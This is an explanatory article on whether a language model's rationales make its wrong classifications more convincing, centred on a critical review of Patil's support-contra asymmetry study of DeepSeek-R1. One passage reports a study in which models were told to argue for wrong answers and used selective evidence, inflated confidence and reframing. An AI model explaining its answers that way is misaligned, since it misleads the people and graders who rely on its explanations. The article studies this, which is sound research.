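# How a language model's explanations can make its wrong predictions more convincing

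## What does it mean for a rationale to amplify a misleading cue?

Text classification means assigning a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a section of the paper for a news story. Older classifiers returned only the label. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can also return a sentence or two supporting the label. Researchers call this text a rationale, or a natural language explanation.

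Rationales are supposed to help people decide whether to rely on an answer, but a rationale that picks out the words pointing to the wrong label can make a mistake look well founded. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) compared the rationales for right and wrong predictions and warned that some may "reinforce incorrect predictions".

### How the label and the rationale come about

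A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the instructions, the text to classify and whatever the model has already written, so the order of label and rationale matters. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the main arrangements. Here x is the input text, ŷ is the label the model gives and z is the rationale. In predict-then-explain, the model draws a label from p(ŷ | x) and then a rationale from p(z | x, ŷ), so the rationale continues from the label whether the label is right or wrong. In explain-then-predict, the model draws the rationale from p(z | x) and then the label from p(ŷ | x, z). Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes intermediate steps before it answers, takes the same form. Joint self-rationalisation trains a single model to generate the pair, p(z,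 ŷ | x).

A rationale can influence the label only if it comes before it, as *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) points out for models that always pick the most likely next token. On three reasoning tasks in that study, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was five to six percentage points more accurate when it explained first.

Even when the rationale comes last, the request for it is in the instructions from the start and may affect the label. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that asking for an explanation can change a model's predictions. The rationale users see may also come from a different model than the one that chose the label. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear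 to be summaries of the model's reasoning and hide the original. In that paper's experiment, DeepSeek R1 answered the questions, a second model summarised its reasoning, and a third wrote explanations of the answers after the fact.

### One headline, two labels

In an invented example, a language model classifies the news item "Chip maker's shares fall after court blocks its new processor". It chooses from World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, the four labels in AG News, a standard collection of news stories for testing classifiers. The true label, meaning the one the dataset records as correct, is Business, though an editor might reasonably hesitate over it. The model's predicted label is Sci/Tech, and it explains, "The story concerns a chip maker and its new processor, which are computing hardware."

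A cue is a word or phrase in the input that counts for or against a label. In this headline, "shares" counts for Business, the true label, and against Sci/Tech, the predicted one. "Chip" and "processor" do the opposite, so they are misleading cues here, though they would be good cues in a review of a new laptop. Calling a cue "supporting" or "contradicting" is therefore unclear without naming the label, since "processor" supports the predicted label and contradicts the true one.

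Every claim in the model's rationale is true, since the company does make chips and processors are hardware. If the rationale misleads, it does so by leaving out "shares".

### Content, cause and effect

Did the rationale amplify "chip" and "processor"? The verb runs together three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim about content is that the rationale cites the misleading cues, which anyone can check by comparing the rationale with the headline. The claim about cause is that "chip" and "processor" led the model to answer Sci/Tech. Testing this requires an experiment on the model, such as replacing the two words and seeing whether the label changes. The claim about effect is that a reader who sees Sci/Tech with the rationale is more convinced than a reader who sees Sci/Tech alone, which requires an experiment on readers.

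Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that makes the prediction convincing, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful.

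Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing it by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Someone who has read the rationale about hardware would expect the model to label "Toy maker's shares fall after court blocks its new doll" as Business. If the model does so, the observer has learned something about it from the rationale.

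The toy headline also shows that one of the three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose the model again labels it Sci/Tech, but because it favors whichever label comes last in its instructions. Suppose also that readers, who can see "shares fall" for themselves, accept Sci/Tech no more often with the hardware rationale than without it. Then only the claim about content holds, because the rationale cites two misleading cues, but these neither caused the error nor made readers more likely to accept the label.

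Now suppose the model does label the toy headline Business, so "chip" and "processor" did push it toward Sci/Tech in the original item. But the rationale for that item is "The story is about a court ruling on an innovation," which mentions neither word. If readers find this rationale weak and are no more inclined to accept Sci/Tech, then the claim about cause is true, but the claims that the rationale mentions the cue and that it persuades readers are false.

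A rationale may make a wrong prediction more convincing without citing a misleading cue. If the model that leans towards the last label writes "This is clearly a technology story," it cites no misleading cue from the headline and reveals nothing about the source of the error, but some readers may still be persuaded by the confident tone. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) instructed three language models to argue for wrong answers and used a fourth to label the persuasive strategies in their explanations. On commonsense questions, it found selective evidence in 67–79% of explanations, inflated confidence in 38–65% and a reframing of the question in 48–57%, depending on the model. These counts do not show which strategies made the explanations convincing, but they suggest that citing favourable words is only one way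 to argue for a wrong answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust the right answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. If the system instead highlighted words when it was wrong and punctuation when it was right, the highlights would make its errors more convincing.

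A rationale can also cite the misleading cue that caused a wrong prediction and still make that prediction less convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that a wrong prediction may come with an explanation that faithfully reflects the reasoning behind it. If "processor" did produce the answer Sci/Tech, the hardware rationale is faithful on that point, and an attentive reader could use it to catch the mistake, because it shows that the model relied on the product and not the share price.

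### Why the comparison is with the bare answer

To amplify something is to make it larger, so the word fits only the claim about effect. The misleading cues are already in the headline, and repeating them in a rationale amplifies them only if someone then gives them more weight. Under predict-then-explain, the rationale can't have caused the error, because the model makes its prediction first. Under explain-then-predict, a rationale that emphasizes "processor" might push the model towards Sci/Tech. But it would then have helped produce the error rather than made an existing error more convincing, so that case belongs under the claim about cause.

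In the strict sense, then, amplification is the rise in a reader's belief in, or acceptance of, a wrong answer when a rationale is added to it. For items where the predicted label differs from the true one:

amplification = P(reader accepts ŷ | x, ŷ, z) − P(reader accepts ŷ | x, ŷ)

Both terms have the same text and the same wrong label, and only the rationale differs. The result can be zero or negative. It also differs from plausibility, because a reader who had already accepted Sci/Tech may find the rationale very convincing even though it can't increase their acceptance.

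Several research groups have arrived at this subtraction or something close to it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) define it for language models that grade answers, as the verdict with the reasoning shown minus the verdict on the answer alone. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) compare people's ratings of an answer with and without an argument for it, and report that wrong answers were rated higher with the argument. Palod and colleagues gave one group of participants only the solution.

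A rationale's amplification is how much more often readers accept the wrong label when they see the rationale than when they see the label alone. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 of 100 people would file the headline under Sci/Tech unaided, 45 accept Sci/Tech when told the model chose it, and 55 accept it when they also see the rationale. Amplification is then 10 percentage points. Comparing with unaided readers would overstate it as 35 points, because 25 of those come from the label.

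A suggested label can influence people even without an explanation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 annotators assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some saw themes suggested by a language model, with no rationale, and adopted them often enough to significantly change the overall distribution of labels. Labels and explanations can also have different effects. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants gave their own answer, then saw an AI prediction, then an explanation. Accuracy rose after the prediction but did not rise again after the explanation. Mean confidence barely changed after the prediction (3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. Comparing only the first and last stages would have wrongly attributed the accuracy gain to the explanation.

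Asking a model for an explanation can change its prediction, so getting the bare answer by running the model a second time without that request may produce a different label. It is safer to use the one output and hide its rationale from half of the readers.

The subtraction shows only that the rationale as a whole made the wrong answer more convincing. The cause could be the cited cues, or merely fluent prose and a firm tone. To attribute the effect to the cues, we also need to compare the hardware rationale with one that is just as fluent and confident but leaves out "chip" and "processor". Tu and colleagues made a similar comparison with their grading models. They interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts, which made nearly all the graders more likely to reject the answer. Replacing those facts with false ones strengthened the effect.

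People who act on a label, such as moderators deciding whether to remove a post, are the most obvious readers at risk. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) compared the labels that people gave to tweets with and without a model's explanations, and found that some explanations led them to misclassify tweets. Annotators' decisions, by contrast, become the true labels against which people later test models. When Schroeder and colleagues used labels made with a model's suggestions as the answer key, the model's measured performance went up significantly. If enough annotators accept Sci/Tech for the chip maker's headline, the dataset will record that error as the correct answer.

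The remaining readers are language models. Developers increasingly use them to grade the output of other models because human grading is slow and expensive. The weaker graders that Tu and colleagues tested accepted more wrong answers when they could see the reasoning. A person who doubts the hardware rationale can reread the headline, but when a model does the grading, there may be no person reading the rationale.

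## Do rationales for wrong predictions cite contradicting words more often?

On three of the four text collections in Avinash Patil's study, one language model's rationales cited contradicting words more often, on average, when its predictions were wrong. The difference was modest. For each news item in AG News, Patil listed five words as contradicting the label. The rationales mentioned about 0.8 of these words when the prediction was right and about 1.2 when it was wrong.

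Patil first posted the study in October 2025 under the name RACE, as a framework for judging how complete a rationale is, and later revised it as *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*. The basic method stayed the same, but the datasets, some of the figures and the emphasis of the conclusions changed. The language model, DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, gave each text a label and a rationale.

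None of the datasets records which words count towards a label. Patil got that information from a reference classifier, a much simpler model that learns a weight for each pairing of a word with a label from texts with known labels. Its weights show directly which words favour which label.

### How the reference classifier weighs words

The classifier needs numbers, so the first step is to turn each text into a list of word scores. Patil used TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, which gives a high score to a word that is frequent in one text but rare in the collection. The documentation of the Python library that Patil used, scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, gives the default formulas:

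tf-idf(w, x) = tf(w, x) × idf(w)

idf(w) = ln[(1 + n) / (1 + df(w))] + 1

tf(w, x) is the number of times word w occurs in text x, n is the number of texts in the collection, and df(w) is the number of those texts that contain w. The library then divides all the scores for a text by the square root of the sum of their squares, so that texts do not get higher scores just for being long.

In scikit-learn's worked example, a document contains one word three times and another word once. The first word occurs in all six documents, so its idf is 1 and its score stays at 3. The second occurs in only two, so its idf is ln(7/3) + 1, or about 1.85. After the division, the scores are 0.85 and 0.52, so the first word's score is only about 1.6 times as high, even though the word appears three times as often.

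TF-IDF takes no account of labels. A linear classifier adds them by learning a weight β(w, y) for each word w and label y, and then scoring every label for a new text:

score(y) = b(y) + Σ tf-idf(w, x) × β(w, y)

The sum runs over the words in the text, and b(y) is a constant for the label. Logistic regression, the reference classifier in both versions of the study, converts these scores into probabilities. Training sets its weights to make the known labels as probable as possible. The revision adds a linear support vector machine (SVM), which uses the same kind of score but with weights fitted to separate the labels by as wide a margin as possible.

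Because the score is a plain sum, each word's share of it is simply its TF-IDF value times its weight. Take the chip maker's headline, which the language model labelled Sci/Tech instead of Business. With invented values, the main contributions to the Sci/Tech score might be:

| Word | TF-IDF value | Weight for Sci/Tech | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| processor | 0.45 | +4.0 | +1.80 |
| chip | 0.40 | +3.0 | +1.20 |
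| new | 0.19 | +1.0 | +0.19 |
| court | 0.30 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| fall | 0.31 | −1.0 | −0.31 |
| shares | 0.29 | −3.0 | −0.87 |

"Processor" and "chip" are the strongest supporting cues for Sci/Tech, and "shares" and "fall" are the strongest contradicting cues for it.

Such a simple model labels topics accurately enough to serve as a reference. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, trained logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of the 50,000 most frequent words in several large datasets. It mislabelled 10.36% of the test items in AG News and 2.63% of those in DBpedia, a set of Wikipedia summaries sorted by type of subject. When they used sequences of up to five words instead, the errors fell to 7.64% and 1.31%, lower than for any of the neural networks in their comparison. Individual words and short phrases evidently contain most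 of the information needed to sort texts like these.

Scores for single words are less informative when meaning depends on how words combine. A classifier that uses them counts "good" in a film review as positive, even in the phrase "not good". Scoring pairs of words can fix that case, but not sarcasm or a sentence whose second half contradicts the first. Patil acknowledges that logistic regression misses such combinations.

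The weights also come from the reference classifier's training, not from DeepSeek-R1. They show that "processor" tends to appear in technology stories, but only an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, such as removing the word from the input, could show that the word led the model to answer Sci/Tech.

### From word weights to coverage

For each text, Patil kept the k words with the largest positive contributions to a label and the k words with the most negative ones. The main results use k = 5. Coverage is the share of each list that the rationale mentions. If S is the list of supporting words, C the list of contradicting words and z the rationale, then:

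supporting coverage = (number of words in S that z mentions) / (number of words in S)

contradicting coverage = (number of words in C that z mentions) / (number of words in C)

Patil defines support and contradiction relative to the predicted label in the revision's abstract, but refers to cues that oppose the true label in the conclusion. When the prediction is wrong, this difference can reverse the meaning of the result. The figures below use the abstract's definition.

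With k = 2, the supporting words for Sci/Tech in the chip maker's headline are "processor" and "chip", and the contradicting words are "shares" and "fall". The model's rationale about computing hardware mentions both supporting words and neither contradicting word, so its supporting coverage is 1 and its contradicting coverage is 0. Patil's result concerns averages over many texts, so an individual wrong prediction like this one can still come with a rationale that scores perfectly on both measures.

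The score depends on what counts as a mention. In the first version, Patil matched words token by token, as exact strings, and by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. Edit distance catches "processors" when the list has "processor", and it consistently raised coverage. Patil took the increase as a sign that rationales often paraphrase the important words, which seems too generous because edit distance compares spelling, not meaning. It would miss "CPU" as a paraphrase of "processor" but could match "stock" with "stack". Patil does note that edit distance can't fully capture whether two expressions mean the same thing.

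Very common words cause a different problem. Almost any rationale contains "the" or "its", so if one of these is on a list, the rationale will cover it by accident. Programmers often delete such words, known as stop words, before training a classifier. But according to scikit-learn's documentation, popular stop-word lists may include words that are highly informative for some tasks, such as "computer". Deleting that word could remove useful evidence when one of the labels is Sci/Tech.

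Coverage also doesn't measure how a rationale uses a word. "Although the shares fell, the story is mainly about hardware" mentions "shares" only to dismiss it, but gets the same credit for the word as a rationale that treats the fall in shares as the main point.

### What the rationales mentioned

Patil averaged coverage separately over right and wrong predictions and subtracted the second average from the first:

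Δ(support) = mean supporting coverage when right − mean supporting coverage when wrong

Δ(contradict) = mean contradicting coverage when right − mean contradicting coverage when wrong

A positive Δ(support) means that rationales for right predictions mention more of the supporting words. A negative Δ(contradict) means that rationales for wrong predictions mention more of the contradicting ones. Patil's term for this pattern is support-contra asymmetry, and a single number combines the two parts:

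Δ* = Δ(support) − Δ(contradict)

For AG News, with logistic regression as the reference classifier and k = 5, the averages were:

| | Right predictions | Wrong predictions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting coverage | 0.534 | 0.472 | +0.062 |
| Contradicting coverage | 0.154 | 0.247 | −0.093 |

The combined asymmetry is 0.062 + 0.093, or 0.155. Compared with rationales for correct predictions, those for wrong predictions mentioned on average about half a contradicting word more and about a third of a supporting word less, out of five of each. Coverage of contradicting words was about 60% higher, but from a low base.

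Even when the prediction was wrong, the AG News rationales mentioned nearly twice as many supporting words as contradicting ones. Supporting words also outnumbered contradicting ones in most of the study's other comparisons. Contradicting words made up about 22% of the listed words mentioned in AG News rationales for right predictions and about 34% in those for wrong ones. The typical rationale for an error therefore looks much like one for a correct answer, with a somewhat larger share of contradicting words.

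### Four datasets

AG News contains the titles and short descriptions of news stories. Zhang and colleagues built the standard version, whose test set has 7,600 items, 1,900 for each of the four labels. Patil used 7,458 items. WikiOntology has 70,000 items in 15 categories and appears to be a form of DBpedia, whose standard test set is the same size but has 14 categories, such as company, athlete and film. IMDB contains 50,000 film reviews labeled positive or negative. The first version also included GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that human annotators had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category.

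Any sample would show some difference in coverage between right and wrong predictions by chance. To estimate how much, Patil used a bootstrap, which imitates collecting new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. Suppose there are 1,000 wrong predictions. A computer picks one at random, records its coverage and puts it back. It does this 1,000 times, so some predictions enter the new sample more than once and others not at all. It then does the same for the right predictions and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, chance in which texts were sampled is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

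The first version gives these results, with the intervals in brackets:

| Dataset | Matching | Δ(support) | Δ(contradict) | Δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiOntology | token | 0.213 [0.143, 0.280] | −0.090 [−0.175, −0.013] | 0.304 [0.201, 0.409] |
| WikiOntology | exact | 0.218 [0.147, 0.287] | −0.089 [−0.173, −0.011] | 0.308 [0.203, 0.414] |
| AG News | token | 0.062 [0.047, 0.077] | −0.092 [−0.107, −0.078] | 0.154 [0.133, 0.175] |
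| AG News | exact | 0.058 [0.043, 0.073] | −0.095 [−0.110, −0.080] | 0.153 [0.132, 0.174] |
| IMDB | token | 0.031 [0.019, 0.042] | −0.016 [−0.027, −0.006] | 0.047 [0.031, 0.062] |
| IMDB | exact | 0.118 [0.105, 0.131] | −0.044 [−0.057, −0.032] | 0.163 [0.145, 0.180] |
| GoEmotions | token | 0.016 [−0.021, 0.053] | 0.002 [−0.028, 0.033] | 0.014 [−0.034, 0.059] |
| GoEmotions | exact | 0.067 [0.028, 0.106] | 0.020 [−0.013, 0.053] | 0.047 [−0.004, 0.098] |

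WikiOntology has by far the largest asymmetry, and most of it comes from supporting words. It also has the widest intervals, with the one for contradicting coverage with token matching spanning 0.162, against 0.029 for AG News. Because coverage must lie between 0 and 1, an interval that wide is possible only if there were fewer than about 300 right predictions or fewer than about 300 wrong ones, presumably the latter. The study's most striking result therefore probably rests on few errors. If the intervals cover all 70,000 items, DeepSeek-R1 was right more than 99.5% of the time, which would be remarkable given that the best classifier Zhang and colleagues tested on DBpedia reached 98.69%. Otherwise, the intervals come from a much smaller sample.

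The evidence is firmer for AG News, where the intervals are narrow and the two kinds of matching agree closely. AG News is also the dataset where contradicting words account for more of the asymmetry than supporting words do, so it best supports the idea that rationales for errors mention misleading cues.

On IMDB the result depends heavily on the word-matching method. Exact matching gives a combined asymmetry more than three times as large as token matching does. Patil concluded that the asymmetry is strongest for topics and only moderate for sentiment, which is true with token matching. With exact matching, however, the asymmetry is slightly larger on IMDB than on AG News (0.163 against 0.153), and the intervals overlap. A list of five words also captures little of a film review, which can run to hundreds of words and praise or complain in many different ways. Patil acknowledges that with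 k fixed at 5, the method may miss evidence spread across a text.

GoEmotions shows no reliable combined asymmetry with either kind of matching. Rationales for right predictions did mention more supporting words under exact matching, but the estimates for contradicting words are close to zero and, if anything, in the opposite direction. Word weights may be a poor guide to fine distinctions between emotions. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, logistic regression on single-word TF-IDF values had an error rate of 6.34% when the labels were positive and negative, and 40.14% when they were one to five stars. Their neural networks did little better on the star ratings, so some of the difficulty comes from the labels. The Reddit comments in GoEmotions are also often short, and TF-IDF values tend to be noisy for very short texts, according to scikit-learn's documentation.

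The first version also has a column of p-values that do not fit the intervals. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference, so an interval that excludes zero should come with a p-value below about 0.05. For most such rows, Patil gives values between 0.988 and 0.996, which taken literally would mean no evidence of a difference. For the combined asymmetry on AG News and IMDB, however, Patil gives "< 0.001".

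Reading the high values as the shares of bootstrap samples in which the difference had the expected sign doesn't quite work either. The AG News difference in supporting coverage is about eight times its standard error, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, so practically all the samples should have had the expected sign, but the column gives only 0.992. The intervals are a better guide because they are centred on the estimates, and the two differences add up to the combined asymmetry apart from rounding.

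### What changed in the revision

Patil dropped GoEmotions from the revision and accurately described the asymmetry as consistent across the three remaining datasets. But someone who reads only the revision won't learn that the pattern failed to appear in a fourth. There may be good reasons to leave GoEmotions out, such as the weakness of word-based classifiers on emotions. Still, the omitted result shows that the finding doesn't hold for every dataset. That matters to a moderator who wants explanations for labels like "annoyance" or "disapproval", because this task is closer to GoEmotions than to AG News.

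The IMDB figures deserve less weight than the AG News figures because they changed between the versions and depend heavily on the kind of matching. For AG News, the differences in the averages above agree with the first version's token-matching results to within 0.001.

In the revision, Patil repeated the analysis with the linear SVM in place of logistic regression, and with lists of different lengths, and the direction of the asymmetry stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one training method or on the choice of five words. But both classifiers add up weighted TF-IDF values, so the SVM is likely to miss whatever logistic regression misses about word order or context.

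The robustness table is also inconsistent, since its figures match the logistic regression results for WikiOntology and IMDB but the SVM results for AG News. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the signs are the same throughout. But the table can't show how the strength of the asymmetry differs between datasets, because part of any difference could come from the change of classifier.

Patil writes in the revision that the asymmetry holds "across tasks and models", where "models" refers to these two reference classifiers. All the rationales came from DeepSeek-R1, so the bootstrap can't show whether another language model would write similar ones. It also can't rule out other explanations for the gap. For example, the texts DeepSeek-R1 got wrong may have been harder to begin with.

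### What Patil concluded

In the first version, Patil presented the method as a way to diagnose explanation quality and warned, based on the errors, that rationales "risk amplifying misleading cues when predictions are incorrect". The high contradicting coverage raised the question of whether the rationales were faithful or were justifications made up afterwards. Patil left that open and cautioned against treating word overlap as evidence of faithful reasoning.

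The revision puts more emphasis on a positive finding. Patil argues that because coverage differs systematically between right and wrong predictions, the content of a rationale has some relation to the predictive evidence in the text and is not "purely unconstrained narrative". The data support this for topic labels, but it is a fairly weak claim. A model that picked its label for some unrelated reason, then searched the text for words to justify it, would also write rationales related to the evidence.

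Neither version of the study tested human readers, so it does not measure whether the rationales make wrong predictions more convincing. In the first version, Patil suggested that future work could have people evaluate how complete the rationales are, but that would not show whether the rationales change anyone's mind.

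## Which label do those words contradict?

Patil's revision gives three answers. In the abstract, Patil sorts words by whether they support or contradict "the predicted label", which most readers would take to mean DeepSeek-R1's own label. Elsewhere, Patil uses "the classifier's predicted class" instead, which is the label the reference classifier gives the same text. In the discussion, the contradicting words are cues against the true label.

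When DeepSeek-R1 and the classifier are both right, their labels match the true label. When DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, its label differs from the true one, and the classifier may predict either of those labels or another one. The choice of which label to compare the words against therefore matters most for rationales that accompany errors.

### One rationale, two opposite scores

The invented weights in the previous section showed what each word in the chip maker's headline adds to the score for Sci/Tech, the language model's wrong answer. This table adds invented weights for Business, the true label:

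| Word | TF-IDF value | Weight for Business | Contribution to Business | Contribution to Sci/Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shares | 0.29 | +8.0 | +2.32 | −0.87 |
| fall | 0.31 | +4.0 | +1.24 | −0.31 |
| court | 0.30 | +1.0 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| new | 0.19 | −1.0 | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| chip | 0.40 | −1.5 | −0.60 | +1.20 |
| processor | 0.45 | −2.0 | −0.90 | +1.80 |
| Total | | | +2.17 | +1.86 |

Leaving aside the remaining words and the constants, and supposing that World and Sports score lower, the classifier answers Business. The language model answered Sci/Tech because the story "concerns a chip maker and its new processor". With two words in each list, its rationale scores as follows:

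| Measured against | Supporting words | Contradicting words | Supporting coverage | Contradicting coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | shares, fall | processor, chip | 0 | 1 |
| Sci/Tech | processor, chip | shares, fall | 1 | 0 |

Measured against Business, the rationale cites only contradicting cues. Measured against Sci/Tech, the same sentence cites only supporting ones.

Measuring against the classifier's class gives the Business scores here because the classifier happens to be right. But if the weight of "shares" for Business were 6 instead of 8, the Business total would drop to 1.59 and the classifier would also predict Sci/Tech. Both scores would then flip, so a weight in another model would make the rationale look completely different.

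### Danger or safeguard?

If the contradicting words oppose the true label, Patil's finding means that when DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, its rationales more often cite words that point away from the right answer. The hardware rationale is an example. It is a coherent case for Sci/Tech and gives the reader no reason to think of Business, so it may well be persuasive. Patil's warning about misleading cues assumes this reading.

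If the contradicting words oppose the model's own label, the finding would describe rationales like this one for Sci/Tech: "The story concerns a chip maker whose shares fell after a court blocked its new processor." A careful reader might notice "shares fell" and wonder why the model didn't choose Business. On this reading, rationales for wrong answers contain more words that contradict the model's label than rationales for right answers do, which could help readers catch the errors.

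If the words contradict the class the classifier predicts, the finding mixes the two cases. Errors that the classifier avoids would belong to the first case, and errors that it shares would belong to the second.

### What happened when Patil removed the words

One clue comes from an experiment in the revision, in which Patil removed words from the AG News items and had the items labelled again. Accuracy was 0.8537 after removing random words and 0.8768 after removing contradicting words. Removing contradicting words fixed 270 errors and introduced 98. The net gain of 172 is 2.3% of the 7,458 items, which matches the difference between the two accuracies, so the counts appear to compare the two kinds of removal with each other. Chance alone would split the 368 changed outcomes about evenly, with 165 to 203 in each direction, so chance doesn't explain the improvement.

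The 270 repaired errors fit better if the removed words contradicted the classifier's class rather than the model's own label. In that case, Patil would have removed "chip" and "processor" from the chip maker's headline and left the falling shares, and the model would probably have corrected itself. If the words contradicted the model's own label, removing them should not have helped much. Patil would have removed "shares" and "fall", leaving a chip maker, a court and a new processor, and the model would have had even less reason to answer Business.

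The removed words could also contradict the true label. In that case, every removal would take away evidence for a wrong answer and should cause few new errors. If the words instead contradict the class the classifier predicted, removing them should cause new errors wherever the classifier is wrong. The 98 new errors therefore slightly favour the predicted class, although any change to a text can change a few close decisions.

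The model's own label isn't ruled out either. Removing random words can delete the word that made an answer right, so some of the 270 "errors" may be answers that the removal made wrong. Comparing each answer with the answer to the original text would avoid this problem.

### Why the removal helps even if the words misled nobody

Even if Patil did use the classifier's class, the accuracy gain wouldn't show that the removed words had misled DeepSeek-R1. If that class is Business, for example, removing every word that counts strongly against Business makes almost any model more likely to answer Business, because the choice of words passes information about the classifier's answer to the language model.

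*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) analyses this problem for methods that highlight the most important parts of an input. Many such methods score each part by how much it favours a chosen class, so parts that count against the class get low scores and are left out. In the paper's example, a patient has a 55% chance of readmission based on the full hospital discharge note, but leaving "denies" out of the phrase "denies chest pain" could raise the apparent chance to 80%. The paper proves that when a method uses the true label to select parts of the input, the selection can predict that label better than the complete input does. When the method uses a model's predicted label instead, the selection can make that prediction look more likely than it is.

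On AG News, pushing DeepSeek-R1 towards the classifier's answer would probably raise its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression on TF-IDF values that was right on 89.6% of the test items, while DeepSeek-R1 was right on 85.4% after random removal. If Patil's classifier was about as accurate as Zhang's, a partial move towards its answers could explain DeepSeek-R1's rise to 87.7%.

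To tell this steering apart from the repair of real confusion, Patil could remove the words that count against an arbitrary label, such as World, and see how often the model then switches to World. If the model switches to an arbitrary label as often as to the classifier's, the original gain is weak evidence of what had gone wrong.

### Evidence for the model's own label

The coverage figures suggest the opposite, because even when the model was wrong, its rationales usually mentioned more supporting words than contradicting ones. We would expect this if Patil measured against the model's own label, since a rationale for Sci/Tech should mostly mention words that favour Sci/Tech.

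The label is unlikely to be the true label. If it were, rationales for wrong answers would have mentioned nearly twice as many words supporting the right answer as contradicting it, and the typical rationale for an error would look nothing like the hardware rationale.

Measuring support and contradiction against the classifier's class could produce the same figures, but only if the classifier made many of the same errors as the language model. When both models wrongly answer Sci/Tech, words that support the classifier's class also support the language model's mistake. We can roughly estimate how many errors they would have to share by assuming that rationales for shared errors have the same coverage as rationales for right predictions, 0.534 supporting and 0.154 contradicting, and that the two values swap when only the language model is wrong. The classifier would then have to share about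 84% of the language model's errors to give the supporting coverage of 0.472 that Patil found in AG News errors, and about 76% to give the contradicting coverage of 0.247.

A much smaller model can share more than half of a large language model's errors. In *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification*, Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy (2026) had three large language models and the smaller mDeBERTa label 1,000 French and Japanese product reviews as positive or negative. Each large language model got 35 to 43 reviews wrong, and mDeBERTa also got 23 or 24 of those wrong, which is between 53% and 66%. The paper reports an error overlap of about 24% between mDeBERTa and each large language model, and concludes that the two kinds of model fail on different reviews, but its counts suggest that the 24% is a share of mDeBERTa's 97 errors.

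That is less than the 76% to 84% needed, but it was measured on product reviews, with two labels instead of four and a different small model. Some shared errors are likely in any case. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives two reasons why models err on the same texts: they have learned from overlapping collections of text, and some texts are ambiguous even to expert human coders. The second reason could also apply to a simple word-based classifier.

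So the removal experiment best fits the classifier's class, while the coverage figures best fit the model's own label. Patil may have used different labels in the two analyses. The warning about misleading cues depends on the true label, which has the weakest support of the three.

### Mixed texts are harder to label

Even if Patil had named one label throughout, the difference in coverage might come from the texts. A story about a technology company's profits contains words that suggest both Business and Sci/Tech, so it is harder to label than a football report, and there are more opposing words that a rationale could include.

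AG News has many such stories. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) notes that Business articles overlap with World in international economic news and with Sci/Tech in coverage of technology companies. In a case study in *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (2022), an expert examined Business items that a model had placed in Sci/Tech and found words such as "google", "hp" and "antitrust". Many of the items were about technology companies. In *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023) grouped test items by the training examples that had most influenced a model's predictions on them. One group contained 45 Business stories, all of which the model had labelled World, perhaps because they named countries. One was about the sales of the "British grocer Tesco".

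In sentiment classification, each language model that Rajiv and colleagues tested misclassified between 14 and 21 positive French reviews as negative, and 67–79% of those reviews contained negative markers such as "mais" (but) or "problème" (problem). The reviewers were satisfied overall but mentioned a fault. The analysis covers only the errors, so it doesn't show how often such words appear in positive reviews that the models classified correctly.

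The effect on coverage could be large because Patil's method lists a fixed number of contradicting words for every text, however weak they are. For a football report labelled Sports, the method may have to fill the list with words like "after", which a rationale needn't mention, whereas the list for the chip maker's headline starts with words that matter.

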